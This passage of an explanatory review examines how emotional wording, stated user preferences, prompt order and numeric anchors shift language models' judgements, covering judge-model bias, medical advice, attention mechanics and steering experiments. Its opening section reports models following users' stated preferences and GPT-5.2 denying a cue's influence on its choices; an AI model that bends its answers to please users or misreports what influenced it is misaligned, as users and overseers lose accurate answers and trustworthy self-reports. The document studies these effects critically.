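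When a user told GPT-5.2 that they preferred to save the old, the preference backfired. The model chose the young group 57% of the time without a cue, 90% when the user preferred to save the young, and 70% when the user preferred to save the old. This pattern persisted in ten rewordings of the preference. An experimenter who tested only the preference for the young would have concluded that the model simply follows the user.

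Backfires were concentrated in a few models. GPT-5.2 produced about 85% of the backfires on BBQ, while DeepSeek V3.2 produced almost none. In the rescue task, the models' written reasoning before a backfire often mentioned fairness or discrimination, as if they were overcorrecting for the pressure. A model may have good reason to disregard a user's wish to favour one group, but it should then keep its original choice rather than move further the other way.

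Reasoning reduced the effect of emotional appeals, stated preferences and role-play by an average of 65% in the rescue task but changed it much less on BBQ. With reasoning, emotional appeals no longer backfired for GPT-5.2 in the rescue task. A third set of questions, about everyday dilemmas, used cues that favoured values such as courage or honesty instead of groups of people. Emotional appeals and stated preferences were the strongest cues there, and cues almost never backfired.

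#### When a model denies the influence

Blandfort and colleagues then asked two models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their choice and whether it had worked. In conditions where a cue had backfired, the models identified the cue in 78% of trials but denied that it had affected them. This figure covers all seven types of cue and almost entirely reflects GPT-5.2, which accounted for 5,100 of the 5,200 trials. DeepSeek admitted an effect in 92% of its 100 trials.

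Many of the denials may be true, although the researchers treat them as inconsistent with the models' choices. A cue can change how often a model makes a choice without affecting every trial. In one example, GPT-5.2 dismissed a rumour that people prefer to save the elderly and said it had chosen the other group because it had three people rather than two. Without any cue, the model chose the larger group more than 95% of the time in comparisons that did not involve wealth, so it would probably have made the same choice without the rumour.

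A stricter test would use pairs of options that the model picks equally often without a cue. If adding a cue raises the share of answers picking one option from 50% to 90%, at least 40 of every 100 answers depend on the cue. A model that denied the influence all 100 times would be wrong at least 40 times.

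## Does emotional wording change quality scores, test answers or medical advice?

In most tests, emotional wording changes quality scores and test answers very little. An irritable tone lowered one judge model's scores by less than 0.1 points out of 10, and emotional opening sentences usually changed accuracy on maths problems by less than one percentage point. Medical advice is less stable. Some models changed many recommendations after small edits to a patient's message, but edits that didn't change the tone often had a similar effect.

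### An irritable answer and a bad review

For *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues had six models answer 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school maths, medicine and social reasoning. They then changed the presentation of each answer in seven ways, each with a positive and a negative version. For example, they attributed the answer to GPT-4 or GPT-2, or added a note that most earlier reviewers had liked or disliked it. Seven judge models scored the answers from 1 to 10. The main prompt told them to be very strict and reply with only a number.

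All seven judges scored the negative versions lower on average, with drops ranging from 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Those averages combine all seven kinds of change. The results below for each kind of change come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average score of 5.84.

| What the researchers changed | Negative version | Positive version |
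|---|---|---|
| Claimed opinion of earlier reviewers | −1.56 | −0.46 |
| Stated identity of the author | −0.94 | −0.19 |
| Citations | −0.79 | +0.02 |
| Length | −0.60 | +0.16 |
| Claimed amount of revision | −0.57 | +0.77 |
| Stated source model | −0.38 | +0.01 |
| "Sentiment" | −0.07 | +0.17 |

The label "sentiment" is misleading for the positive half of its row. One of the original answers explains that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees must be in a forest. The negative version opens with "How could this be any clearer?" and calls the moss "wretched". The positive version contains no positive emotion. The researchers told a language model to add objective, neutral and scholarly terms, so the moss and trees became "taxonomically associated with a forest biome". The 0.17-point rise is therefore better understood as an effect of scholarly vocabulary. The rise was between 0.21 and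 0.34 points on four benchmarks that test factual knowledge and at most 0.10 on the other five.

The experiment supports only the conclusion that an exasperated, gloomy tone hardly lowers this judge's scores. It doesn't show how the judge would respond to warmth, enthusiasm or grief. The result for the negative version could also combine two opposing effects, because "How could this be any clearer?" expresses certainty as well as irritation. If the judge rewards certainty and penalises irritation, its scores might barely change.

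Claimed disapproval had more than twenty times the effect of negative sentiment, but part of that effect came from mentioning the reviewers' opinion at all. A note that reviewers had liked the answer also lowered the score, by 0.46 points. On average, mentioning their opinion lowered the score by about 1.0 point, and the drop was about 0.55 points larger when the opinion was bad and 0.55 points smaller when it was good.

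Xu, Li and colleagues treat the whole drop as bias, partly because human annotators rated answers with and without such notes as equally good. But the annotators compared the two versions directly, so they could see that the answers were identical. The judge was given only one version, and the published judging prompts contain the answer without the question. A judge given only "the answer is (B)" has little to check, so other people's opinions are reasonable evidence. An irritable tone offers no such evidence, which may partly explain why it had little effect on the judge.

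### Tone and confidence in other judges

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, included newer judges such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had GPT-4o add one of 11 features, including emotional tone, to good answers to 50 questions. Almost all the altered versions scored lower on average than the originals. Stylistic changes tended to affect scores less than false content did. With GPT-4o as the judge, for example, extra length lowered the average from 9.12 to 8.78, while irrelevant or incorrect references lowered it to 3.94.

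This is weak evidence about tone because GPT-4o revised each version until it scored at least 9 out of 10 with GPT-4o as judge, which would remove the cases where emotion did the most damage. That filter is also hard to reconcile with the later average of 3.94 from the same judge. And since the original answers already averaged above 9, a pleasant tone could raise the score very little.

Confident wording has a much clearer effect than emotional wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave six model reviewers confident and hesitant versions of research papers, and found that the reviewers consistently favoured the confident writing. In one example, the confident version says that studying such effects "poses a clear methodological challenge", while the hesitant version says that it "appears challenging". Each reviewer received one version at a time, so it could not have picked the bolder of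 the two by comparing them. Changing the review instructions did not reverse the effect.

The contrast with the irritable answers makes some sense, because hedging weakens a paper's claims, while calling the moss "wretched" doesn't change where the man is. But the two experiments used different judges and very different texts, so they can't show how much more confidence matters than emotion.

### Emotional sentences before test questions

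Some earlier research suggested that emotional prompts could improve a model's performance. *Large language models understand and can be enhanced by emotional stimuli* (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds emotional phrases to a task, and a 2024 paper on NegativePrompt did the same with negative emotions. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* gives little support to the idea that any fixed emotion helps in general.

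Its main experiment tested three models at temperature zero on school maths, difficult general reasoning, medical exams, reading comprehension, everyday science and social situations. The researchers preceded each question with a short sentence, written by GPT-4o, that expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. One example was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

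Emotional sentences barely changed accuracy on maths and medical questions. Accuracy varied a little more in reading comprehension and everyday science, where emotional sentences tended to lower it slightly. It varied most on SocialIQA, a test about people's motives and reactions, but no emotion consistently raised or lowered it. The variation may be wider there because a model treats "I feel like crying over this mess" as part of the social scene it has to interpret, while it can more easily ignore the same sentence before an arithmetic problem.

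#### Early and late emotion in maths problems

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers also put the emotional sentence in the middle or at the end of a problem, or had the whole problem paraphrased. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six emotions.

| Model | No emotion | Sentence first | Sentence last | Whole problem paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
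| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 90.5% |

None of the four models showed emotional anchoring in the strict sense, which would mean a larger effect when the emotional sentence came first than when it came last. DeepSeek was slightly less accurate with the sentence at the end, and the other three models' accuracy was almost the same in both positions. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by about a point in both positions, but there was no neutral sentence for comparison, so it is unclear whether the emotional wording caused the drop or any extra sentence would have.

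Paraphrasing lowered each model's score by 3 to 4 points, far more than adding a sentence did. Part of that drop could have occurred because paraphrasing damaged the problems themselves. Dokme and colleagues checked for this by rewriting their emotional problems back into neutral language, but the GSM8K results include no such check.

#### Stronger emotions and a choice of emotion

Stronger wording made little difference either. On medical exam questions, the researchers compared statements such as "I am sad", "I am very sad" and "I am extremely sad". Accuracy fell slightly as the wording grew stronger, but the pattern varied between models and emotions, and no model's accuracy dropped sharply.

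Graduate students also wrote emotional sentences for some of the medical questions. Qwen3-14B did about as well with these as with GPT-4o's sentences. Only 219 questions had usable answers, so one percentage point is about two questions, and the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

The researchers also trained a small program called EmotionRL to choose one of the six emotions for each question. On all five tasks, it did at least as well as the average of the six emotions when each was used for every question. The researchers conclude that emotion contains a weak signal that a system can use by matching the emotion to the question. That may be right, but the average is a low standard to beat. A program that chose among six neutral sentences might produce similar gains, because small changes to a prompt can help on some questions and hurt on others.

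### "Colorful" and "uncertain" patients

Medical advice is a harder test because patients normally describe their own symptoms, and their tone may carry information. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on three yes/no decisions: whether a patient can manage at home, whether they need to see a clinician, and whether they need a test, referral or other medical resource. Three physicians read each version of a case, and no physician saw more than one version of the same case. The physicians' majority decision on the original version counted as correct.

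GPT-4o rewrote patients' messages in a "colorful" or an "uncertain" tone, but neither added much emotion. The colorful version mainly added words such as "really" and "very". For example, one patient's post was changed to say that their arms "really sometimes hurt" after a sneeze. The uncertain version of the same post replaced "Should I be worried?!" with "I'm not sure if I should be worried?", which is arguably calmer.

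#### Why the largest drops are misleading

Qwen2.5-32B made the correct decision about managing at home in 84.4% of the original cases and 65.6% of the colorful ones. About 7 points of this 18.8-point gap come from the choice of cases, not from tone. The original set includes exam-style descriptions by third parties, while the colorful set covers only forum posts and messages to cancer doctors, because only those had patients' own words to rewrite. Qwen was right on about 77.5% of the original versions of those posts and messages.

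The physicians' measured accuracy was inflated for the original cases, because each physician who read an original case helped to determine which decision counted as correct. Those who read a rewritten version had no such advantage, so their measured accuracy could be lower even if the new wording had no effect.

Gourabathina and colleagues also compared the two versions of each case, using only cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same for both. The table shows the change in accuracy, averaged over the three decisions. It includes two other rewrites, one that swapped the patient's gender and one that removed it.

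| Rater | Colorful | Uncertain | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.4 | −5.4 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.9 | −5.9 | −2.6 | −1.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.3 | +1.3 | −0.8 | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −14.8 | −16.2 | −9.5 | −11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.7 | −13.4 | −13.9 | −15.8 |

For GPT-4o and Llama, changes in tone lowered accuracy more than changes in gender did. This is some evidence that tone has a real effect, though the gender columns also include the exam-style cases. MedGemma was steadier, but it had the lowest accuracy of the five models to begin with.

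DeepSeek's drop in accuracy probably has little to do with tone. Its accuracy in judging whether the patient needed to see a clinician fell from about 83% to about 61% after every kind of rewrite, including the one that mainly swapped "he" and "she". The similar drops suggest a common cause, perhaps something about GPT-4o's rewriting or the way the researchers processed the new versions. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4o rewrite each case without changing its tone or gender.

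The physicians appear consistent largely because the selection keeps only cases where their majority did not change. For the two tone rewrites, it removed between 9.4% and 26.5% of cases, with the highest share for decisions about managing at home. Different physicians read the two versions, so ordinary disagreement explains some of the changes in the majority. The experiment shows that several models changed their advice in cases where the physicians as a group did not, but it can't show that physicians ignore tone.

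It is also less clear than in a maths problem whether the models were wrong to change their answers. A patient who writes that something "really" hurts may be in more severe pain, which matters when deciding on care. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes/no decision doesn't prove that two messages are clinically equivalent.

#### Anxious patients at discharge

A patient's anxiety may affect how a model speaks to them more than the facts it gives. In *DischargeSim*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 18 models explain discharge instructions to simulated patients who acted anxious, neutral or avoidant. A judge model rated replies to anxious patients as more supportive, while the factual accuracy of the written summaries stayed about the same.

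An anxious patient also asks different questions, which changes the whole conversation, so this was not a paired test of tone. The stable accuracy is also unsurprising, since the models could consult the full medical record throughout. Among six Qwen models, the larger ones changed their communication strategies less between neutral and anxious patients, with a correlation of −0.91 between model size and the amount of change.

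### Why are the effects larger in moral cases?

Emotion may have so little effect on maths because each question has a fixed correct answer. If a model is nearly certain of that answer, a small influence rarely changes it, as Huang's formula for yes/no answers predicts. Social questions and medical decisions leave more room for doubt, and their results varied more. This explanation works less well for the irritable answers, because a quality score has no fixed correct value. Llama-3.1-8B's average of 5.84 left plenty of room for change, and a claimed bad review lowered it by more than a point.

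Differences in capability don't explain that result either, because Llama-3.1-8B was also tested in Saim and Jiang's moral experiment. A negative emotion lowered its ratings there by about 9% of the scale's range, while negative sentiment in an answer lowered the quality scores it gave by less than 1%. Capability may still matter when comparing models, as the Qwen results for anxious patients suggest.

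The moral experiment also manipulated emotion more strongly, with emotions chosen for contrast and a prompt that drew attention to them. But intensity alone seems to have little effect when the emotion is irrelevant, since models answered medical exam questions about as accurately even for "extremely" sad users.

Relevance is a more likely reason for much of the difference. A narrator's remorse is relevant to how the model judges their conduct, but a user's anger has no bearing on the answer to a sum. None of these experiments kept the text and the model the same while changing only the question. In the cashier's case, a researcher could add that the cashier felt remorse about a past argument with the owner, then ask how much money was missing, how well written the account is and how wrong the theft was. If the remorse changed only the last answer, the difference could not come from the model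 or the strength of the wording.

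## What inside a model could produce these effects?

Order can affect a language model's judgement because the model processes each word using only that word and the ones before it. Training can strengthen the influence of the beginning or the end of a text. Researchers have also found patterns inside models that track emotion, and altering these patterns changes some models' moral ratings. These experiments don't yet show that emotional wording in an ordinary prompt changes a judgement in the same way.

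### Reading from left to right

Most large language models are decoders, a type of neural network that represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its state. The network updates these states in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's state, in proportions that the model has learned. A decoder's attention is causal, which means that a token's state can include information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The model computes its answer from the state of the last token, which can include information from the whole prompt.

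Suppose the cashier's case consists of two short sentences, and each word is one token. The table shows which words each token can draw on for each order of the sentences.

| Token | "Cashier filmed. Colleague indebted." | "Colleague indebted. Cashier filmed." |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier | Cashier | Colleague, indebted, Cashier |
| filmed | Cashier, filmed | all four words |
| Colleague | Cashier, filmed, Colleague | Colleague |
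| indebted | all four words | Colleague, indebted |

In the first order, the model's representation of the colleague's debt can reflect the film of the cashier, but its representation of the film can't reflect the debt. The second order reverses this. The last token draws on all four words in both orders, but the internal states for those words differ between the two.

Early words also reach the last token by more routes. To see how much this could matter, suppose that each token simply averages everything it can draw on, a much cruder rule than real attention. After one layer, each word makes up a quarter of the last token's state. In the second layer, the last token averages the four tokens' new states. "Cashier", if it comes first, is already part of all four, so its share is

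¼(1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 52%

The last word, "indebted", is part of only one of the four states, so its share is ¼ × ¼, or 6%.

| Word | One layer | Two layers | Two layers, each token keeping half of its own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 25% | 52% | 26% |
| filmed | 25% | 27% | 19% |
| Colleague | 25% | 15% | 16% |
| indebted | 25% | 6% | 39% |

The last column is closer to a real network, which has residual connections that add a token's previous state to its new one. In that column, the first and last words have the most influence, and the middle ones have the least.

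*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a general formula for simple averaging without residual connections. If x is a token's relative position, from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end, its influence after H layers is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every position has the same influence. With two or more, influence grows without limit towards the start of the prompt, even before training. But *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that large trained models don't concentrate all their attention on the first token, so its theory includes residual connections. In the small example, keeping half of each state raises the second sentence's share from 21% to 55%. Causal attention makes order matter, but it doesn't by itself determine whether a model shows primacy or recency.

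### Options before evidence

Causal attention should do most harm when a model reads the answer options before the relevant evidence. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested this with 21 small decoder models on four sets of reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which was almost the same as with no passage.

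This gap of 14.7 percentage points shrank to 2.3 in encoder-decoder models, whose encoder lets every token in the prompt draw on every other. It was 0.02 points in encoder-only models, which also process text in both directions. The near-zero gap would be weaker evidence if those older models were mostly guessing, because guesses are equally accurate in either order.

Forgetting the options doesn't explain the gap, because the decoders repeated them at least as well when the passage came last. Unfamiliarity with the layout probably isn't the main cause either, since five worked examples of it raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

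The strongest evidence comes from activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. Ok and Lee ran the prompt with the passage last, but replaced the states of the option tokens with those from a run with the passage first, where the options could draw on it. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, about 40% of the gap between the two orders. When they kept the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. This is well below the accuracy with the passage last, so the block probably did some damage that reordering doesn't.

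These results show that causal attention can produce a large order effect when the options come before the evidence and so cannot attend to it. Reversing two pieces of evidence is a smaller change, because the question can still come after both. To test the criminal cases in the same way, researchers would copy the model's internal states for the incriminating part from one order into the other and check whether the guilt rating shifts accordingly.

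### What recall training adds

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) asked whether the demands of training could create primacy and recency. They trained networks from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the network had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven words, with the number chosen at random. It therefore needed the last word every time, but the seventh from the end only one time in seven.

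| Network | Training task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Llama (decoders) | Free recall | Near-perfect recall, usually starting from the first word |
| GPT-2 and Llama | Running span | Recency |
| GPT-2 | Both tasks | Best recall at the beginning and end |
| Llama | Both tasks | Near-perfect recall, starting from either end |
| Recurrent network | Free recall | Primacy |
| T5 (encoder-decoder) | Free recall | No preference for any position |

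The recency effect is easy to explain, because the running-span task rewards attention to the end of the list. The primacy effect is more surprising, since free recall rewards every position equally. A recurrent network has no causal attention, but it also reads from left to right, carrying a single state from one word to the next, whereas T5's encoder can use the whole list at once. This contrast suggests that left-to-right processing helps to produce a preference for the beginning even when the task rewards all positions equally, although these networks also differ in other ways.

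In many decoders, the first token also receives a large share of attention even when it carries little meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers where this pattern was strongest. This worsened free recall, especially of the first word, but did not significantly change performance on running span. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the advantage for words at the beginning and end disappeared. Disrupting whole layers is imprecise, but disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only locally.

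Training probably requires a model to recall both recent and much earlier text, because predicting the next word sometimes depends on the previous sentence and sometimes on a name from the first page. Differences in how often each is needed could help explain why GPT-OSS-20B favours the first score level in a rubric and Gemma-3-27B favours the last. But even if a model can recall both the camera evidence and the colleague's debt, it might give more weight to whichever came last.

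Models may also find facts by their place in a list. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that a model's internal state when it reads a question contains a kind of address for the relevant fact, based on how many facts came before it. The addresses of facts in the middle of a list are closer together, which could make those facts easier to confuse with their neighbours.

### How to find and change a direction for tone

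Researchers look for tone inside a model by comparing its internal states for emotional and neutral texts. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

v = average state for emotional texts − average state for neutral texts

Steering adds this direction to the model's state while it processes another text:

h′ = h + α · v/‖v‖

Here h is the original state, h′ is the new one, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and α is the strength of the intervention. If a state had only two numbers, and angry texts averaged (3, 1) while neutral texts averaged (1, 1), the direction v would be (2, 0). Steering at strength 4 would then change a state of (0, 5) to (4, 5). A negative α pushes the state the other way. The prompt stays the same, so a change in the answer must come from the intervention.

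Any large enough disturbance might change an answer. The usual control is therefore to add a random direction of the same length.

### Steering a judge model's scores

Xu, Li and colleagues used this method to study surface cues that lowered judge models' scores, such as a note claiming that most earlier reviewers disliked an answer. For each cue, they estimated directions from answers that lost at least two points when the cue was added. They then used these directions to steer Llama-3.1-8B as it scored unaltered answers.

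The table shows how far the distribution of scores moved, in points on the 10-point scale. It compares the effect of the written cue with the effects of steering along that cue's direction, other cues' directions and random directions.

| Cue | Written cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed bad reviews | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's stated identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
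| Claimed lack of revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Each cue's own direction had at least six times the effect of random directions, so the result isn't just a reaction to disturbance. But random directions are a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they rarely point towards anything that affects the score. The other cues' directions are a stricter control, and they had less than half the effect of the cue's own. This suggests that each direction contains something specific to its cue as well as a shared tendency to lower scores.

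Steering had a larger effect than the written cue partly because the researchers searched for the strongest intervention that still produced valid scores and disrupted the ranking of answers no more than the written cue did. The size of the shift therefore measures how far steering along the direction can move scores, but not how much the direction contributes when a judge reads an ordinary note.

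The researchers also subtracted the directions from answers that had lost points. For the three cues tested, this closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the altered and original score distributions, or 45% to 54% on answers they hadn't used to estimate the direction. But they had estimated the directions from answers with lower scores, so subtracting one could raise a score even if the written cue had lowered it in some other way. They claim only that these directions are sufficient to control scores, not that written cues normally work through them.

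The experiment did not steer any direction for sentiment, and the irritable wording had barely changed this judge's scores, so the results support an internal explanation for bias from claimed reviews but not for bias from emotional tone.

### Disgust, anger and blame

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered several small models with directions for specific emotions. They gave the steered models short moral cases, including one about a man who eats his dog after a car has killed it, and had them rate their agreement with statements about each act from 1 to 5. They measured condemnation by averaging the ratings for wrongness and punishment.

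Steering models towards disgust raised their condemnation, but cases that a model judged more harmful still received more of it. In a separate set of legal cases, such as one about a salesman who hides a defect in a used car, steering towards anger tended to increase blame and recommended punishment when the models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the effect was weaker, absent or reversed in some models.

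A general tendency to agree could produce part of this pattern, because agreement with "The person should be blamed" counts as blame. The researchers showed the response options in both orders, which controls for position but not for agreement. The moral cases also included the statement "I would engage in this behavior". If disgust steering merely made a model more likely to agree, the model should also agree more with this statement.

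The directions may also represent more than the emotions they are named after. In the human experiments that Tak and colleagues cite, anger made people less generous towards welfare recipients, but steering towards anger often made the models more generous. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger direction may mix anger with moral outrage or compassion. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly found that the effects of emotion steering in economic games depended on the model and the task, and sometimes reversed the human pattern.

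Strong steering can interfere with the task itself. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards fear and offered it $100 today or $105 tomorrow, the model wrote "I'm shaking" in its reasoning, then became confused about whether it had to pick the better or the worse option. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. A changed judgement under strong steering may therefore reflect confusion as well as emotion.

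Telling a model to act afraid had a different effect from steering it along an emotion direction. The prompted models reasoned calmly about what a frightened person would do, and one model refused every gamble even when told to feel only mild fear. Steering produced smaller changes that still depended on the size of the reward. Emotional words in a prompt can therefore change an answer through an explicit inference about what the user wants, rather than through a shift along an emotion direction.

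### Good news and bad news

Models may not represent positive and negative emotion as opposite ends of one scale. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small models sets of sentences, each set about a single event. In one set, the writer was accepted into a PhD programme, was rejected from it, or just received an email about it. Venkatesh then measured whether the model's next word was more likely to be something like "congratulations" or "sorry".

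Venkatesh then copied the internal state from an emotional sentence into the neutral sentence, one layer at a time. The largest effect came 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news, but only 14% to 27% of the way through for bad news. One possible reason is that a word such as "rejected" is easy to recognise as negative, while recognising a warm reply requires more context.

The finding about bad news is less secure. The paper defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score, but bad news should lower the score. If the calculation included the sign of each change, the supposed peak could be a layer where copying the state had little effect. The steering results fit this concern. Adding the good-news direction shifted replies towards the positive for 92% to 100% of neutral sentences. The bad-news direction, taken from the supposed early peak, had a weak effect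 in the two Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in Llama.

These models were also preparing a reply to someone, not judging a case. "Congratulations" is the right response to an acceptance, so the experiment shows how a model handles relevant emotion, not whether irrelevant emotion influences its judgement.

### Does emotional text act through these directions?

An internal explanation of emotional anchoring depends on three separate claims:

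- The model represents the emotional tone of a text.
- Changing that representation changes the model's judgement.
- Ordinary emotional wording changes the judgement by changing that representation.

There is good evidence that models represent emotions internally. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models. A simple classifier that used only these directions could tell positive from negative tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that the main axis separating emotions in two other open models correlated with valence at up to 0.76 and 0.83. A model can distinguish happy texts from sad ones without feeling anything, and the other two claims don't require feelings either.

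The steering results of Tak and colleagues suggest that changing an emotion representation can change moral ratings, at least in some small models. This may not be true of every emotion representation. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) identified directions for empathy inside three models, but altering them produced at most partial changes in how empathetic the models' replies were.

The claim about ordinary wording remains unproven. *Under Pressure* (2026) found that emotionally framed messages changed both the behaviour and the internal states of small models, but it did not show that the internal changes caused the behavioural ones. Khan and colleagues tested for a causal link more directly by removing the emotion directions while the Qwen models labelled tweets as positive or negative. This lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with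 a matched effect on the models' states. For film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models and could have been chance. The classifier could predict sentiment from these directions with about 90% accuracy, but the models hardly depended on them, perhaps because other parts of their states contain the same information.

Labelling sentiment is also a task in which emotion is relevant. For the cashier's case, an experimenter could start with a neutral and an emotional version that receive average guilt ratings of 5.0 and 5.6. The model would then read the emotional version again, but with its position along the emotion direction reset to the value from the neutral version:

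h′ = h_emotional + [(h_neutral − h_emotional) · u] u

Here u is the emotion direction scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. If the rating fell to 5.1, while the same reset along random directions left it at 5.6, about five-sixths of the effect would depend on the emotion direction. If the rating stayed at 5.6 after both resets, the wording must have changed the judgement in some other way.

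## Do early numbers and emotional passages act on models as they do on people?

Early numbers pull many models' estimates towards them, as they do people's. Depending on the model, the question and the test design, the estimates may not move at all or may move almost all the way to the number. There is much less evidence on emotional passages. Models told to feel an emotion often choose differently, but this doesn't show that an unrelated sad story affects how a model judges the next case.

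### The wheel and the anchoring index

Kapetanovic and colleagues start from the best-known anchoring experiment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. People saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

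The anchoring index expresses the pull as a share of the distance between the two anchors:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The index doesn't show whether both anchors had an effect. If people who saw no number also gave a median of 25%, only the 65 would have shifted the estimates, so a full test needs a group without an anchor.

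Psychologists have two main explanations for the effect. The first is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at 65%, decide that it is too high, and move down only until they reach a figure that seems plausible. The second is selective recall, in which considering whether the true figure could be 65% brings to mind facts that fit a high figure, such as the names of many African countries, and people then draw on those facts for their own estimate. Extra effort should reduce the effect if adjustment is the cause, but if selective recall is the cause, it should help less than deliberately looking for facts that count against the first number.

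Neither explanation is easy to apply to a model that replies with a single number, because it writes no intermediate estimates and lists no facts. The closest equivalent to selective recall would be the anchor changing which associations the network activates before it answers.

### How models' indices compare with people's

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) ran two tests on 11 models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. The first had 60 questions, such as how many fjords there are in Norway. The model said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then estimated the answer. It usually did this 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. The second test had 40 questions, such as how much a pelican weighs, each preceded by an irrelevant statement about the number on a slot machine.

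| Model | Anchoring index, related number | Questions affected by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 29% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 15% |

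Huang and colleagues put the usual human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models anchor at least as strongly as people. Six of the eleven models do, but the other five, including the three most capable, fall below that range.

These figures probably overstate how strongly anchors pull estimates towards them. The researchers averaged the absolute value of the index across questions, so an estimate that moves away from the anchor raises the average as much as one that moves towards it. If the index were +0.3 on half of the questions and −0.3 on the rest, the reported average would be 0.3 instead of zero. The slot-machine test also counts a question as affected if the answers change enough in either direction.

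#### What the model already knows

A model that knows the answer may ignore the anchor completely. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found a median anchoring index of exactly 0 when GPT-OSS-120B answered general-knowledge questions. For questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose's comparison figure for humans is about 0.49.

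When a question concerns an invented commodity and the prompt contains only one number, that number may be the best available guess, so an index near 1 isn't necessarily evidence of bias. Human anchoring is most interesting when people know something about the answer but not enough to be sure, and Bose did not test questions of that kind.

Anchoring may depend on a model's confidence as well as its knowledge. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and remain susceptible when they are right but have low confidence. This would make anchoring similar to order effects, which are largest when a judgement is close.

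#### How much the set-up matters

Other designs give very different results. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gave six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, prompts modelled on the wheel experiment and recorded the probability they assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. Replacing an anchor of 10 with 65 typically raised the expected answer by 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13. The shift in the original experiment was 20 points, but the comparison is loose because this human figure comes from one question, whereas the model figure is a median across six models that answered five other questions. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question out of the average because it might have been in the models' training data.

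In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran a single anchoring test in 2,430 versions, combining nine models with different questions, system prompts, distances between anchors, ways of introducing the number and rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1 depending on these choices. A researcher who reported only a few versions could conclude that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that their answers move away from the anchor.

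#### Anchoring across the layers

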